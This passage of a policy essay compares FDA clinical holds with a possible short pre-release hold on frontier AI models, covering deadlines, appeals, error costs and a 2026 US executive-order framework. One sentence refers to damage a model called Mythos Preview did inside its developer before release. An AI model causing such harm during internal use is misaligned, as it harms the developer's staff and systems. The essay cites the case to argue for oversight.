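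Most releases don't need the stricter default. It makes sense only for models above a published capability threshold, and ordinary updates could go ahead without a filing.

### Orders, reasons and appeals

A regulator facing a dangerous AI release would need to act at least as quickly as FDA, which can order a hold by telephone. The order must still identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reason for the hold. FDA then has thirty days to provide a full written explanation. It first proposed fifteen, but extended the limit because fifteen days might be too short to write a complete one.

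A thirty-day wait for a written explanation is tolerable when a few dozen volunteers are waiting for a trial, but it is too long for a hosted model that many organizations already use. A regulator with enough evidence to switch off such a model should be able to write down most of that evidence within a few days, leaving out what would help attackers. The delay is less disruptive if the model's weights are not yet published, but the developer still can't begin a repair until it knows what is wrong.

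FDA must answer a sponsor's full response to a clinical hold within thirty days. This deadline was not in the original rules. FDA added it in 1998 because Congress had required it in the Modernization Act. Agencies are less eager to set deadlines for themselves than for companies, so an AI law should probably include this one from the start. If the agency is late, the hold should continue, as it does for drugs, since otherwise a staff shortage could allow the release of a dangerous model.

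The appeal is the weakest part of the drug precedent. FDA tried a formal appeals process in the 1980s and dropped it after finding that sponsors had rarely used it successfully. Commenters had called it too complex for small disputes and too inflexible for big scientific ones. FDA replaced it with an ombudsman for procedural complaints, informal meetings for scientific ones, and outside experts where feasible. That may be enough for companies and officials who deal with each other for decades over one trial at a time, but it would give little protection to a company whose main product the government had taken offline.

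Drug law already gives sponsors more protection against termination of an IND than against a clinical hold. Before terminating an IND, FDA normally proposes it in writing and gives the sponsor thirty days to respond. If FDA rejects the response, the sponsor can ask for a hearing. A hold on a major AI release may cost more than the termination of a small drug program, so a hearing before someone outside the agency that issued the order seems a reasonable minimum. The hold should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could file one and publish the weights the same day.

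In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro doubts that any procedure would keep politics out of approval decisions. He argues that once a company needs permission, it will compete on its standing with regulators as well as on technical merit. As an example, he says Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's releases. The Cato Institute shares this worry and thinks even the FDA could delay drugs for political reasons.

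The danger is real, and publishing the grounds for a hold would reduce it but not remove it. But the government didn't need a hold power to take Fable 5 offline. Cato concludes from that episode that companies that refuse supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, and calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits. Officials who lack a hold power may improvise, so the political objection supports a narrow power with written reasons about as well as it supports having no power.

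Under a small provision of the drug rules, anything FDA tells a sponsor about a study's deficiencies is only advice unless a hold order comes with it. A similar rule for AI would help, because developers would know that an official's telephone call was a request and that only a signed order required them to act.

### What a mistaken hold costs

Examiners would sometimes, perhaps often, hold safe models. Suppose developers file twenty advanced models a year, one of which is dangerous, and examiners catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average they would hold 2.7 models a year, of which 1.9, or about 70%, would be safe.

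The power may still be worth having, because a single dangerous model might do more harm than many short delays, but it is important to correct mistaken holds quickly. If each mistaken hold lasted sixty days, the public would lose 114 days of access a year across all models. If each lasted fifteen, it would lose about 28. Under FDA's timetable a mistaken hold can easily last sixty days, since the agency may take thirty to explain the hold and another thirty to answer the sponsor. The original review can add another thirty days.

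FDA takes these costs seriously in its rules. It can hold a later-phase study over its design only if the design is "clearly deficient," a standard meant to put a substantial burden on the agency. FDA also tries to keep holds narrow. When a commenter asked whether it would stop a study with six investigators because one was unqualified, FDA replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part. For a hosted model, the equivalent is a hold on one capability or one group of users. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could hold general release but let network defenders keep their access, which would preserve much of the benefit.

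Castro's objection about delay applies most strongly to full approval. He notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop models in months. A thirty-day review is a much smaller burden. If a developer finishes a major model every four months, the review delays each release by a month, but the public still gets three a year.

A wait before release can also slow development if the developer can't use the model internally in the meantime. If its researchers needed each model to build the next, a one-month wait would turn a four-month cycle into five months, and over two years the company would produce about five models instead of six. A review that restricts internal use therefore slows development more than one that restricts only release, but it guards against the kind of damage that Mythos Preview did inside Anthropic before any customer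 had it.

Castro also considers the drug analogy misplaced because a model is an information product, more like a book than a medicine, and American law has long rejected government approval of publications. This free-speech objection has some force for published weights, whose legal status is still unsettled, though these are also the releases where delay would do the most good. It has less force for a hosted agent that logs in to other people's computers.

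He adds that foreign open-weight models would remain available whatever the US government did, and he would rather improve weak computer security and pay for more government testing. Both are worth doing, but fixing security takes time, and a short hold can provide some of that time, at least until a foreign model catches up.

### The American framework compared with a hold

The United States has had something like a thirty-day clock for AI since June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials until August 1 to develop a voluntary framework, and they finished it that month.

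| | Clinical hold | US framework for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What it covers | Most unapproved drugs in US studies on people | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Review period | Thirty days | Up to thirty days |
| Power to extend the wait | Yes, by order | None |
| Who decides | A named division director | The NSA director decides which models count; various officials review them |
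| Standard | Published grounds | Unpublished, with benchmarks that may be classified |
| Reasons | In writing, within thirty days | Results go to the developer "as appropriate" |
| Answer to the company's response | Within thirty days | No deadline in the order |
| Appeal | Request for reconsideration | Little ability to challenge a designation |

The thirty days seem to have come from bargaining. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The briefing also places the review before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners". If so, it comes before limited access, which is the stage where a clinical hold would apply if the comparison with drugs were taken literally.

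The AI executive order gives the government time to review a model but no power to block its release, whereas FDA can block a trial. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section creates a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An examiner who found something alarming on day 29 could only ask the company to wait. The export-control order on Fable 5 did impose a suspension similar to a clinical hold, but it set no deadlines for reasons or answers.

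Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detail on how the review works. During the thirty days, companies would restrict their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. This is stricter than the drug rules, which don't require an IND for laboratory work. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

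The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers can do little to contest a decision that their model is covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for such decisions.

The administration decided not to publish the framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or which partners will get early access. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released the framework.

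Some secrecy is defensible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. A public test of hacking skill could show attackers which skills the government fears most. FDA generally keeps even the existence of a sponsor's IND secret, but it publishes the grounds on which it will stop a study. The government could likewise classify its test questions and still tell developers which models are covered, who decides and how to object.

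### What companies and Congress have proposed

The law that Anthropic supported in June would go further than the voluntary framework because it includes the power to block unsafe releases. Amodei's November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would start earlier, requiring risk assessments and outside testing and letting government block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That wait would restrict a company's internal use of its own product. The clinical hold offers little guidance on such restrictions, except that Phase 1 rules would cover employees who volunteered to take a drug.

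OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the day of the executive order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews it provision by provision as a guide for Congress and notes that it appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The blueprint is not binding, even on OpenAI. Only legislation could give developers FDA's combination of a compulsory filing, a fixed deadline and a duty on government to answer.

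Legislation would also need enforcement, which Carpenter and Ezell consider one of the two greatest obstacles to an FDA-style system. Even FDA struggles to make companies finish promised work after it has approved a drug. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. FDA has more leverage before approval because the company still wants its drug approved. A compulsory hold would give an AI regulator similar leverage before release, if the regulator knew the model existed. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-center operators could help reveal it, although this would become less reliable if training needed less computing power.

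Carpenter and Ezell don't think any of these obstacles makes the approach impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. AI regulation could likewise start with reporting and a short hold, then add requirements as testing improved. They acknowledge that the weakness of this gradual approach is that the worst harm might come first and be hard to recover from.

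FDA also considered letting sponsors of Phase 1 trials submit their filings to independent "Outside Review Boards" instead of to the agency. The plan, meant to relieve FDA's reviewers, resembles current proposals for private AI evaluators. Six comments supported the idea and twelve opposed it. Opponents feared that sponsors would shop around for lenient boards, and that a board might go easy on a company that gave large grants to the board's parent institution. FDA asked for further comments on a possible pilot program.

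The same problem would arise if an AI developer could choose and pay the evaluators who decided whether to release its model. Evaluators inside the company are still useful, because they can see things that a government examiner with thirty days might miss. They could send their findings to the regulator without having the power to lift a hold.
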